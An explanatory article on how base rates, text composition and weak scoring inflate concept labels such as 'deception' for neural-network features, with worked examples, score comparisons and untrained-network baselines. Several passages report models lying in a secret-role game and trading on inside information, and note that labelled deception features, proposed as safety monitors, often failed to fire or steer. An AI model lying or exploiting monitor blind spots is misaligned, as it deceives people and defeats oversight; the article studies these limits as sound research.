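# How base rates and text composition inflate concept labels in neural network interpretability

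## What is a concept label, and how can it be wrong?

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a neural network, and much of their work is naming what they find. When a neuron, or a direction in the network's internal numbers, becomes active on certain texts, they give it a concept label, which is a human-readable name such as "deception", "refusal" or "reasoning". Some people hope to build safety tools on these labels, such as a monitor that raises an alarm whenever a neuron or direction labeled "deception" becomes active, so it matters whether the labels are right. A label can be wrong because it describes something that merely tends to accompany whatever the network responds to. This error is easy to miss because the label may still fit the texts it came from almost perfectly.

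A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a list of numbers, usually a few thousand, which its layers update in turn before the model predicts the next token. The numbers at a given layer are called activations. A direction is a fixed set of weights, one for each activation. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives a single score for each token. A neuron is the simplest direction, with a weight of one on its own activation and zero on all the others. Most labelling work assumes that many concepts correspond to directions. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat this assumption as an approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others.

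### Three routes to a label

One way to get a concept label is to train a probe, a simple classifier, on a model's activations. A researcher collects passages that contain a lie and passages that do not, saves the model's activations $h$ from one layer on each passage, and fits weights $w$ and an offset $b$ so that $w^\top h + b$ is high for the lies and low for the rest. The weights are a direction, which is called the lie direction because someone labeled those passages "lie". Fitting the probe does not test whether that name is correct, because the probe can use any difference between the two sets of passages. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a probe for parts of speech can succeed by detecting how frequent a word is, since frequency and part of speech are correlated.

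The other two routes often start from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that breaks activations into parts. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, at the time the medium-sized model of the AI company Anthropic. Their SAE approximates the activations $x$ as

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where each $d_i$ is a learned direction, or feature, and $f_i(x)$ is the strength of that feature at the token, which is zero or more. Training penalises both the error of the approximation and the total strength of the features, so that only a few are active at once. The largest of their SAEs had about 34 million features, and fewer than 300 were active on an average token. Nobody tells the SAE what any feature should mean. The names come later.

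One way to name features is to contrast two sets of texts. Researchers run the model on both sets, average each feature's strength over each set, and keep the features whose averages differ most. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) does this with truthful and deceptive inputs, picks out the two features in each layer that differ most, and describes them as "deception-associated features".

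The remaining method is to look at the texts on which a feature is most active and ask what they have in common. Templeton and colleagues illustrated each feature with samples from its top 20 texts. Nobody can read the texts for millions of features, so a language model reads them and writes the labels, which is known as automatic labelling.

### A feature labelled "deception"

In an invented example, a feature responds to dialogue in fiction. The twenty passages on which it is most active include a husband explaining away a late night and a spy giving a false name at a border, so a language model given those passages wrongly labels the feature "deception". Characters in novels often lie, because lying helps drive the plot, and the passages with the strongest activity happened to show them doing so.

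Suppose a researcher tests this label on a collection of thrillers. A judge finds deception in most of the passages on which the feature is active, but would also find it in most of the other passages. A concept's base rate is the share of all the texts in a collection that contain it, and when the base rate is high, the label scores well for any feature. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate this with six pictures (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a neuron that is active only on the dogs and the cat. If the score is the share of pictures that fit the label among those that activate the neuron, "pet" and "animal" both get 100%. But "animal" fits all six pictures, so it would get 100% for any neuron.

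A feature that is active on nearly all text can cause the same error. One test in *SAE-Audit* (2026) scores features on passages that a language model wrote to match their labels. Ordinary neurons and random directions still scored 36–66% on passages written for another feature's label, because they are active on almost any text. SAE features scored 2–4% on such mismatched passages.

Now suppose the test collection is a general mix of news, manuals, forum posts and some novels. Deception is uncommon in these texts, so the base rate no longer makes the label look better than it is, and the active passages do contain more deception than the rest. But nearly all of the active passages come from novels. The composition of a set of texts is its mix of sources, topics, formats, lengths and tokens. Here the active passages differ from the comparison passages in composition as well as in how much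 deception they contain.

Labels found by contrasting two sets of texts have this problem too, because the sets rarely differ in only one way. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) gave a Llama model 149 prompts with an incentive to trade on inside information. They then ranked SAE features by how much their average activity differed between the cases where the model traded and the cases where it refused. The top features they list have labels such as "Financial trading transactions", "Securities market regulation" and "Quantity fields in structured data". DeLeeuw and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the SAE captures patterns of ethical decision-making, but the labels could be explained at least as well by one group of texts containing more material about trading than the other.

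The trigger can also be something visible in the text. If the feature responds to an opening quotation mark, or to words such as "whispered" and "swore", it will be active on the lying husband and the lying spy, but also on a character who asks for the salt. A word, template or length that triggers a feature in this way is a surface cue. Labels written from top examples alone are prone to miss surface cues because the examples have so much in common. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026), which studies neurons in image models, adds images that resemble the top examples but barely activate the neuron, so that properties shared by both groups can be ruled out as explanations. The equivalent for the "deception" feature would be fictional dialogue on which the feature is inactive. A researcher who looked for such dialogue would find almost none, which should raise doubts about the label.

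Fiction and quotation marks are both confounds, meaning properties that vary together with the concept and could explain the result in its place. More data of the same kind does not solve this problem. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that testing whether sentiment varies independently of topic requires cases where one changes and the other stays the same. For "deception", a carelessly built dataset would contain lies from novels and honest reports. Adding honest dialogue from novels and lies from emails or company reports gives all four combinations of honesty and genre, which is called a crossed design.

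### What a score has to beat

A common score for probes and features is the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen text with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen text without it. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means that the order is fully reversed. As a detector of lies, the same fiction feature can come close to all three values, depending on which texts are compared. Its AUROC is near 1 for lies from novels against honest news reports, about 0.5 for the same lies against honest dialogue from novels, and near 0 for lies from emails against honest dialogue from novels.

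The AUROC always compares one positive with one negative, so it does not rise just because a concept is common. But it hardly fell for rare concepts when Oikarinen and colleagues took correct concept labels and added an equal number of wrong ones at random, which should lower a score. Only five of the 18 scores they examined passed both this test and its converse, in which they deleted half of the correct labels.

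A score also needs to be compared with a null distribution, which is the range of scores that the same procedure gives when the claimed relation is absent. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, built one for a contrast between a model's answers to introspective questions and its recipes and repair instructions. They pooled all the answers, split them at random into groups of the original sizes, and recorded the largest difference in average activity that any feature showed, repeating this 200 times. Recording the largest difference matters because an SAE has tens of thousands of features, and the best of them will look impressive by chance. The effect of chance can be considerable. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), an untrained SAE matched human annotations of images increasingly well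 as its size grew from 128 to 4,096 features.

Shuffling rules out little besides chance, because it breaks every link between texts and groups at once. A feature for quotation marks would beat the shuffled scores as easily as a feature for deception. A matched null is a null distribution whose comparison items share the confounds. For the "deception" feature, these items could be other passages of fictional dialogue, or other features that are active equally often. A matched null controls only for the confounds the researcher matched. For example, *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) pairs features by how often they are active, and notes that the pairs may still differ in syntax, position or meaning.

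### Four claims under one name

Someone who calls a feature "deception" may mean any of four things:

1. **Correlation.** The feature is more active on texts with deception than on texts without it.
2. **Decodability.** A classifier can work out from the activations whether a text contains deception.
3. **Selectivity.** The feature responds to deception and not to its usual companions, such as fiction or quotation marks.
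4. **Use.** The model's output depends on the feature, and depends on it as a sign of deception.

Correlation measures how closely one feature tracks a concept. A concept can be decodable from the activations as a whole even if no single number in them tracks it well, because a probe can combine thousands of these numbers.

A confound most directly undermines a claim of selectivity, which requires ruling out such rival explanations. A claim of correlation still holds for the collection tested, where the feature is more active on deceptive texts, but may fail in the next one. With decodability, the probe's accuracy is genuine, but it may have recovered whether a text is fiction. In that case, "deception is decodable" is true only of a collection where the deceptive texts are also the fictional ones. Joshi and colleagues, who use refusal as their example, accept the inference from predictive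 activations to "refusal is decodable from this layer", but not to the claim that the model represents or computes refusal there.

Whether the model uses a feature is a separate question, and correlational evidence would not establish that it does, even without confounds. Early work on probes largely assumed such use, according to *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021). To test it, researchers have to remove the feature or add more of it and see whether the output changes.

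In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that reads truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They listed the SAE features most aligned with the probe and the features to which the model's true-or-false answer was most sensitive. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both lists. Removing shared features flipped 13–27% of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that only the probe relied on flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. Conversely, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), a study of image models that count objects, reports activations that changed the model's answer when the researchers swapped them, even though a probe could recover little about the count from them.

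Intervening on a feature does not rule out confounds either. Removing the fiction feature might well change how the model writes a lying character, since it would change how the model writes every character. A label may even correctly describe when a feature is active but not what it does. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied a feature in a small Gemma model that was most active on disclaimers of the "as an AI" sort. When they reduced its strength, the model began to speak as a collective "we" rather than simply dropping the disclaimers.

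A deception label can also be wrong because the feature responds to text about lying rather than to the model's own lying. Templeton and colleagues, who found features for lying and deception in Claude 3 Sonnet, warned that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different. DeLeeuw and colleagues put models into a game that rewarded lying about their secret role, and all 38 models lied at least once. Most of the automatically labelled deception features they examined did not activate during the lies, and turning such features up or down in Llama 3.3 70B did not stop the lying. One would expect these results if the features respond to stories about deceit, but the experiments were small and preliminary and did not test that explanation against others.

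A confounded label does not show that the model lacks the concept. If the "deception" feature turns out to follow fictional dialogue, the model may still represent deception in another layer, across several features, or in a form that a linear probe cannot read. Barez and colleagues say it is a misuse of probing to conclude from a poor probe result that a concept is "not encoded". They also caution that a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusal may be only one of several ways in which that model represents refusal. Finding the confound does not settle what the feature responds to either. It could respond to both fiction and deceit, and more strongly to the two together, but only texts that separate them would reveal this.

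## How do base rates and the mix of texts inflate a label's score?

Suppose 60% of the texts in a collection express some emotion, and a feature that has nothing to do with emotion is labeled "emotion". If the feature is active on 100 of the texts, 60 of them, give or take about five, will express emotion, roughly the same share as in the whole collection. Someone who saw only that 60 of the 100 texts matched might well call the label roughly right.

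The simplest correction is to divide by the base rate, which gives the lift:

$$\text{lift} = \frac{P(\text{concept} \mid \text{active})}{P(\text{concept})}$$

Here the lift is 60% / 60% = 1. Aside from random variation, it will be 1 for any feature that is active on an arbitrary selection of texts, however common the concept is. If 90 of the 100 texts expressed emotion, the lift would be 90% / 60% = 1.5.

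Lifts are hard to compare across concepts because a concept's lift cannot exceed one divided by its base rate. The maximum is 1.67 for a concept in 60% of texts and 100 for a concept in 1% of texts, so a lift of 1.6 is near the maximum for the first concept and far below it for the second. Lift is also noisy for rare concepts. If a concept occurs in one text in a thousand and a feature is active on 20 texts, a single accidental match puts the concept in 5% of the feature's texts and gives a lift of 50. About 2% of unrelated features would have such a match, or hundreds of features in an SAE with tens of thousands.

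### Lift and the fiction feature

Lift corrects for a common concept but not for composition, because it compares the active texts with the whole collection even if they all come from one part of it. Take the invented feature that responds to fiction but carries the label "deception", and a collection of 10,000 texts:

| Source | Texts | With deception | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 1,000 | 90 | 9% |
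| Everything else | 9,000 | 10 | 0.1% |
| Whole collection | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

The feature is active on 100 of the fiction texts, independently of whether they contain deception. About nine of them do, since 9% of the fiction contains deception. That rate is nine times the 1% rate in the whole collection, so the lift is 9. When the comparison is limited to fiction, the base rate is also 9%, so the lift is 1.

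### The matched expectation

To correct for composition, the researcher can work out how often the concept would turn up if the feature had its actual mix of sources but no connection to the concept within any of them. Write $a$ for "the feature is active", $c$ for "the text contains the concept" and $s$ for a source. The rate of the concept among active texts is an average over sources:

$$P(c \mid a) = \sum_s P(s \mid a)\, P(c \mid s, a)$$

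If the feature's activity is unrelated to the concept within each source, then $P(c \mid s, a)$ is just $P(c \mid s)$, the concept's base rate in that source. Substituting this gives the matched expectation:

$$E = \sum_s P(s \mid a)\, P(c \mid s)$$

For the fiction feature, all the active texts are fiction, so $E$ is 9%, which is the rate the researcher observed. If 80 of the active texts were fiction and 20 were not, $E$ would be 0.8 × 9% + 0.2 × 0.1%, or about 7%.

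The lift then splits into two factors:

$$\text{lift} = \frac{E}{P(c)} \times \frac{P(c \mid a)}{E}$$

The first factor depends on which sources the feature is active in, and the second on which texts it is active on within those sources. The fiction feature's lift of 9 is 9 × 1. A feature active on 100 fiction texts, of which 45 contain deception, has a lift of 45, or 9 × 5, so it tracks something related to deception within fiction. A perfect detector, active on exactly the 100 deceptive texts, has a lift of 100, or about 8.1 × 12.3. Its first factor is large because most of the deception in this collection is in fiction. A second factor close to 1 is therefore the warning sign of a confound, and a large first factor alone does not prove one.

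If the researcher's list of sources groups thrillers and nature poems together as "fiction", a feature that responds to thrillers but not to deception will still score above the matched expectation. A null that also matches properties such as token frequency and position takes more work to build. A source in which the feature is active on every text provides no information about the label, because the observed and expected rates are then equal by construction.

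Epidemiologists use the same calculation, called indirect standardization, to compare death rates between hospitals. They estimate how many deaths a standard hospital would have had with the same patients, and divide the actual number of deaths by that estimate. *Hospital Standardized Mortality Ratio* (Pouw, Peelen and colleagues, 2013) warns against ranking hospitals by this ratio. In its example, two hospitals each lose 3% of their urgent patients and 4% of the rest, where the expected rates are 6% and 2%. The hospital with 20% urgent patients has 1.36 times the expected deaths, and the one with 80% has 0.61 times, although a given patient would be equally safe in either. Similarly, two features that behave identically within every source could have different ratios $P(c \mid a)/E$, because each is compared with its own expectation, so the ratio is a poor basis for ranking features against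 each other.

One remedy is to weight every feature's within-source rates by the same mix of sources, but this requires every feature to be active reasonably often in every source. The distortion may also be small in practice. When Pouw and colleagues gave 61 Dutch hospitals the same average share of urgent patients, no hospital's ratio changed by more than 6%. But the hospitals' actual shares ranged only from 38% to 76%, whereas a feature can easily have all of its active texts in one source.

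### Which scores pass the sanity tests?

Another score might work better than lift. Oikarinen and colleagues compared 18 scores, starting with a "pets" neuron that is active only on the two dogs and the cat among six animal pictures. They treat the label as a prediction of the neuron's activity, so their "recall" is the share of active inputs that carry the concept, and their "precision" is the share of inputs carrying the concept that activate the neuron. The two terms swap if the neuron is treated as a detector of the concept. A third score, intersection over union (IoU), is the number of pictures that both fit the label and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do either or both. The lift column below is calculated from the same six pictures.

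| Label | "Recall" | "Precision" | IoU | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 2 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 2 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Lift, unlike "recall", gives a lower score to the overly general label "animal", but it does not distinguish "pet" from the overly specific "dog" and "cat". Only IoU ranks "pet" above all the other labels.

The missing-labels test deletes half of the correct labels, which makes a concept label too specific. The extra-labels test adds as many wrong ones, which makes it too general. Oikarinen and colleagues ran both tests on real neurons from vision and language models and on simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly. A score passed only if it fell noticeably in more than 90% of cases in every test. The table shows the results on real neurons for some of the 18 scores.

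| Score | Fell with missing labels | Fell with extra labels | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | pass |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | pass |
| AUPRC | 96% | 99% | pass |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | pass |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | pass |
| "Recall" | 99% | 0% | fail |
| AUC | 95% | 59% | fail |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 88% | 60% | fail |
| Inverse AUC | 53% | 100% | fail |
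| Difference in mean activation | 60% | 99% | fail |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve. AUC here means the AUROC for predicting the neuron's activity from the label. The AUROC usually reported for probes and features instead measures how well activity predicts the concept, and the table lists it as inverse AUC. Researchers also use the difference in mean activation between two sets of texts to pick out features.

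Most of the failures come from rare concepts. On neurons active on more than 10% of inputs, every score except "recall" passed the extra-labels test. The perfect deception detector is active on far fewer inputs, exactly 100 of 10,000 texts. If we widen its label to cover 100 other texts at random, half of the label's positives are wrong. F1 falls from 1 to 0.67, IoU to 0.5 and correlation to 0.70. AUC falls only to 0.995, because it averages over 9,900 inactive texts and the label is right about 9,800 of them.

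Top-and-random sampling, which is common in automatic labelling, causes a similar failure in an otherwise sound score. It draws half of the test sample from the inputs with the strongest activity and half at random from the whole collection. Oikarinen and colleagues tested a version with 25 inputs in each half. If 1% of all texts are false positives, 25 random texts will contain 0.25 false positives on average, so the sample will usually contain no sign that the label is too general.

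*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) argues that AUROC is not too optimistic when positives are rare, as is commonly claimed, because its meaning as a probability does not depend on how common they are. AUPRC does depend on that, which may or may not be desirable. The paper also argues that the order in which a score ranks models matters more than the score's size. By that standard AUC was adequate in the example above, because 1 is still more than 0.995, but with real neurons such a small gap can easily disappear in noise. Oikarinen and colleagues also scored every pairing of neuron and label for neurons whose function they knew, and measured how well the correct pairs outranked the incorrect ones. Correlation did best, with 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.77 for AUC, 0.67 for "recall" and 0.66 for top-and-random correlation. Most of these neurons were output neurons,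 however, and the researchers caution that hidden neurons may behave differently.

Researchers have reason to oversample active inputs when a feature is rarely active. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* describes a hypothetical feature that responds to mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, and is therefore active on about 0.01% of tokens. A random test set will probably mention neither, so it would contain no active inputs on which to test a label. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, keep the oversampling but correct for it. They mostly show raters the images that are likely to matter for the correlation, then give each image less weight the more they oversampled it. This lets them estimate the correlation over all images with about a thirtieth of the ratings that uniform sampling needs.

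The same experiments illustrate another way a low base rate distorts scores. Their raters erred about 13% of the time. If a concept is in 100 of 10,000 inputs, raters with that error rate will correctly mark about 87 of the 100 and wrongly mark nearly 1,300 others, so more than nine in ten of their marks will be false. A language model judge with the same error rate would have the same problem.

### Why a good score does not remove composition

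Suppose the fiction feature is active on all 1,000 fiction texts. Its AUROC for detecting deception is 0.90, and its correlation with deception is 0.27. A feature active on 1,000 random texts would have an AUROC of about 0.5 and a correlation of about 0. So correlation, which performed best in the sanity tests, also suggests a connection between the feature and deception that does not exist within fiction.

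The sanity tests could not have caught this, because they add and remove labels at random, and the overlap between fiction and deception is not random. Oikarinen and colleagues say that passing the tests is necessary but not sufficient. All 18 scores are computed from only two lists, the neuron's activations and the labels for the same inputs. Neither list shows which texts are fiction, so no formula that uses only those two can correct for the overlap. The matched expectation can because it also uses a list of each text's source.

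A score that passes the tests does help identify the right label if someone proposes it. The label "fiction" would have a correlation of 1 with this feature, well above that of "deception". But the researcher has to think of "fiction", and the collection has to contain texts on which the two labels differ. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives an example of a dataset that lacks such texts. A feature is active on "Tom" only when it follows "Hello", and in the dataset "Tom" always follows "Hello". The labels "Tom" and "Tom after Hello" both get a perfect score, and no score computed on that dataset can separate them.

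### Changing the collection

If a score depends on the mix of inputs, changing the mix may change the label. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) reported that neurons in BERT, an early language model, seemed to encode a single simple concept on one dataset but showed a different pattern on another. The paper advised researchers to test hypotheses on several datasets. Oikarinen and colleagues suspect that the choice of score also contributed, because the BERT study looked only at the inputs that activated a neuron most strongly, which amounts to measuring "recall".

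A study of image models suggests that a neuron's label depends on the dataset as well as the score. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) labelled 123 neurons in a scene-classification network twice, using two sets of annotated photographs, ADE20k and Pascal. Each neuron got the concept with the highest IoU, a score that passes both sanity tests. The two labels were very different for 60 of the 123 neurons, or 69 by the count in the paper's appendix. One neuron was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. Only seven of the 69 neurons responded strongly to both of their labels, so neurons that respond to several concepts seem to explain few of the differences. However, many of the winning labels were weak. "Pool table" won with an IoU of only 0.069, and when all the candidates fit badly, a small change in the images can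 change the winner.

Ramaswamy and colleagues found the same problem in probes. For each of 32 concepts, they trained separate probes on two image datasets, ADE20k and Pascal. The probes detected their concepts well, with an average AUROC above 0.85, but the directions of the two probes for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only 0.078, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. The researchers suspect that the makeup of the datasets is responsible. Dogs are in 12.0% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k images, and Pascal's bedroom images tend to be close views of a person or animal asleep on a bed. Composition may not explain the whole difference, since many directions can separate the same two groups of images. Comparing probes trained on two halves of one dataset would show how much similarity to expect when the composition is the same.

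They advise labeling a model with data that resembles its training data. This guards against errors from an unusual collection of texts, but not against a confound that is also in the training data. If deception is concentrated in fiction in the training data too, a representative sample will reproduce the error.

In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) measured how consistent automatic labelling scores for SAE features in language models are when the texts change. They scored about 250 features from each of two models on two general web collections (the Pile and C4), Wikipedia and computer code. For each type of score they computed a reliability, which is 1 if every feature keeps its score from one collection to the next and about 0 if the scores are unrelated. Reliability ranged from 0.03 to 0.15 for the smaller model, Pythia-160M, and from 0.02 to 0.41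 for the larger, Apertus-8B. The averages did not show this inconsistency. On Pythia, for example, the mean score for telling active passages from inactive ones stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 on all four collections.

Some features may be specific to one kind of text, such as code, so their scores should change between collections. But that can hardly explain why the ten best features on the Pile and the ten best on C4, by one of the scores, overlapped less than chance would predict. The mix of texts also can't explain all of the instability, because reliability was still between about −0.08 and 0.35 when van der Ben and colleagues drew new examples from the same collection. A researcher whose label does worse on a new collection should therefore first redraw examples from the old one, to see how much the score changes when the mix of texts stays the same.

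## Why do features of an untrained network also receive convincing labels?

An untrained network has random weights and has learned nothing about deception, refusal or any other concept. If labels for its features score as well as labels for a trained network's features, the scores cannot show that training produced the concepts in the labels. Label scores from untrained networks therefore provide a null distribution for automatic labelling.

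### How automatic labelling works

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 write labels for the neurons of GPT-2, a much smaller model. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source version for SAEs that can label a million features for about $200. It has three steps:

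1. Run the SAE on a large collection of text (they used 10 million tokens, mostly web pages) and record where each feature is active.
2. Show a language model 40 short passages on which the feature is active, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed, and ask it for a short description. This is the label.
3. Give the label to a language model along with other passages, and measure how well it can predict the feature's activity from the label.

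The passages are only 32 tokens long, so Paulo and colleagues expect the method to do badly on features that depend on longer contexts. This matters for a label like "deception", because whether a statement is a lie often depends on something said much earlier.

There are several ways to do the third step. The three most common reward different things:

| Score | Task for the scoring model | What earns a high score |
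|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict the feature's strength at every token | Finding the right tokens, and how strongly each activates the feature |
| Detection | Say which passages activate the feature | Describing the right kind of passage |
| Fuzzing | Say in which passages the marked tokens are the active ones | Finding the right tokens |

Suppose a feature is active on the word "bank" only in texts about rivers, and its label is "the word 'bank'". This label should score well on fuzzing, because the wrongly marked tokens will rarely be "bank". It may score worse on detection if the test includes passages about money that contain "bank". Paulo and colleagues warn of this problem, especially for common tokens, and recommend using both scores. But an uncommon word rarely appears in a random sample of passages where the feature is inactive, so a label that only names such a word can score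 well on detection too.

The scores partly agree with human judgment. When people rated 81 labels, their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection. However, the raters were also judging whether the label fit the text, not whether the network had learned the concept. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 neurons more strictly. Even the most confident labels had high error rates, and the neurons had little or none of the causal effect their labels implied.

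### Five versions of the same network

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested automatic labelling on Pythia, a family of open language models, using models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on several layers of five versions of each model. The versions differ in their weights and in their token embeddings, which are the lists of numbers a model looks up for each token before its first layer.

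| Version | Weights of the layers | Token embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Randomized, embeddings kept | Random | Trained |
| Randomized, embeddings included | Random | Random, but fixed for each token |
| Step 0 | As they were before training | As they were before training |
| Control | Trained | New random noise every time a token appears |

Heap and colleagues made the two randomized versions by drawing new weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. They then sampled 100 features from each SAE, had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model write and test the labels, and computed an AUROC from the fuzzing answers.

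In the largest model, the trained version's fuzzing scores overlapped with those of all three random versions, while the control scored near chance. Trained and random scores were also similar in many layers of the smaller models. Detection gave similar results, which is reassuring because fuzzing is unreliable for individual features. When van der Ben and colleagues reworded the labels, the reliability of the fuzzing scores was only about 0.25, compared with 0.82 to 0.93 for detection.

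The control scored near chance even though its layers were fully trained, so a lack of training can't be the reason for its low score. It lacks an embedding that stays the same each time a token appears. All three untrained versions have one, and their labels scored well.

### Why a fixed embedding is enough

Suppose the word "papers" has the same random embedding, a list of numbers, wherever it appears. Each layer adds to this list without erasing it, and a random layer still does the same calculation every time. The activations on "papers" will therefore resemble each other and differ from those on other words. An SAE has to approximate activations using few features at a time, and a feature for "papers" is one good way to do this.

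Heap and colleagues make this argument mathematically for a single layer without nonlinear steps. Suppose the input is a sparse sum $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are directions and most entries of $z$ are zero. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The directions have changed from $D$ to $WD$, but the same few entries of $z$ are active, so an SAE could still find them. This argument does not apply to the nonlinear steps in real networks. In experiments, Heap and colleagues found some evidence that small random networks preserve sparse structure in their input and may even add to it. They leave open which of these effects explains the results on Pythia.

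A feature that is active on only one word is easy to label. The same word is marked in every example passage, so the first language model gives that word as the label and the second searches for it. In the control, "papers" has a different embedding each time it appears, so no feature can be consistently active on it and there is no pattern to label.

Some of the labels sound much more abstract than "the word 'papers'". Heap and colleagues published a random sample of features from the 6.9-billion-parameter model, and one from a randomized version is labeled "Nouns representing individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something". In its top three passages, the feature is active only on "Stark", in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Another label mentions religion, and its feature is active on "Christian", but two of the top three passages are about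 Hans Christian Andersen.

The language model that writes the labels has learned what the words mean, so it can supply a concept that the network being studied lacks. It could easily give the label "deception" to a feature of a random network that is active on the word "lie". Vague labels may also get partial credit. "Stark" is at least part of a name, so a label about nouns for individuals could help a scoring model reject passages where the marked token is a comma or a verb.

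### Token entropy

Heap and colleagues looked for a measure that would separate the trained model from the random ones, and tried token entropy. Take the passages on which a feature is most active, and let $p_v$ be the share of the feature's total activity that falls on token $v$. The entropy is

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

The entropy is zero if all the activity is on one token, and about 2.1 (using natural logarithms) if the activity is spread evenly over eight tokens.

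In the trained models, entropy rose with depth, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties that many different words can express. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. In the control, where the features were active on many tokens for no discernible reason, it was high at every depth. High entropy is therefore a good sign only if the label also scores well.

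Plotting the two measures together for individual features shows a clearer difference. In the random versions of the largest model, features that were active on more tokens tended to have lower-scoring labels. The trained model showed a weaker form of this tendency, but it also had features with both high entropy and high scores. Researchers who want evidence that a feature reflects training can look for this combination.

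Entropy is only a rough guide to abstractness, as Heap and colleagues acknowledge. It also doesn't rule out confounds that involve many words, such as fictional dialogue.

### When trained networks do score higher

Automatic labelling sometimes distinguishes trained networks from untrained ones. Heap and colleagues cite *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), which found that the scores distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one. Many of the random model's features were active on a single token, such as "span" or "nature". Others were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognizable kinds of text, such as computer code, and Bricken and colleagues could not find sensible interpretations for them.

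The gap was also larger in the smallest Pythia models than in the largest. Heap and colleagues speculate that larger models score higher because their SAEs are larger, which makes each feature more specific and easier to label. But their tests provide little support for this. Scores stayed about the same when they varied the size of the SAEs on the 160-million-parameter model eightfold. On the one-billion-parameter model, scores were similar even for SAEs with a thirty-second of the usual number of features.

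In another exception, Karvonen and colleagues found in 2024 that SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues point out that in language, a concept often corresponds to a word that appears rarely, so the input is already sparse in a meaningful way. This need not be true of chess concepts such as a knight fork (a knight attacking two pieces at once). A fork also depends on where several pieces stand, so a feature that copies one input token could not detect it. If this is the explanation, random networks should do worst on concepts that no single word indicates, which probably include many that matter for safety.

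*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for features directly in language models' activations, without an SAE, and found a large gap between trained and untrained models. Trained Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models scored 0.76 to 0.84, and untrained ones scored 0.60 to 0.68. None of 175 candidate features passed the paper's threshold in the untrained Qwen and Gemma models, and 11 did in the untrained Mistral model. The paper attributes the untrained models' scores above 0.5 to similarities between token embeddings that persist through the random layers, which fits the explanation above.

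So labels for trained and untrained networks do not always score similarly, but they do often enough that a good score alone shows only that a label predicts a feature's activity, not that training produced the concept. Similar scores also do not show that the trained network lacks the concept, and Heap and colleagues explicitly do not claim this.

Researchers still use the score to measure interpretability. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports a score of 0.87 for neurons in a network designed so that few are active at once, compared with 0.61 for an ordinary network that predicts text equally well. Limiting the number of active neurons might make them easier to label even before training. Scoring an untrained network of the same design would show how much of the gap comes from this effect.

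### What if part of the SAE is random?

A related test keeps the trained network but makes the SAE partly random. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which contains the features' directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with one of these parts restricted. They fixed the encoder at random values, fixed the decoder at random values, or let each decoder direction move only slightly from its random starting point. In the last version, called the "soft-frozen" SAE, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

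For one common type of SAE, labels for the soft-frozen version predicted activity with 88% accuracy, compared with 90% for the fully trained version. This gap is close to the measurement noise. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) repeated a similar test on another Gemma SAE and estimated that two single runs must differ by about 1.6 percentage points for the difference to be reliable.

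Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current scores cannot show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. But the soft-frozen SAE is less random than its name suggests, because its encoder is still trained. The encoder determines which texts activate a feature, and the label describes those texts. When the researchers fixed the encoder instead, only about 30% of the features had labels that were more than 70% accurate.

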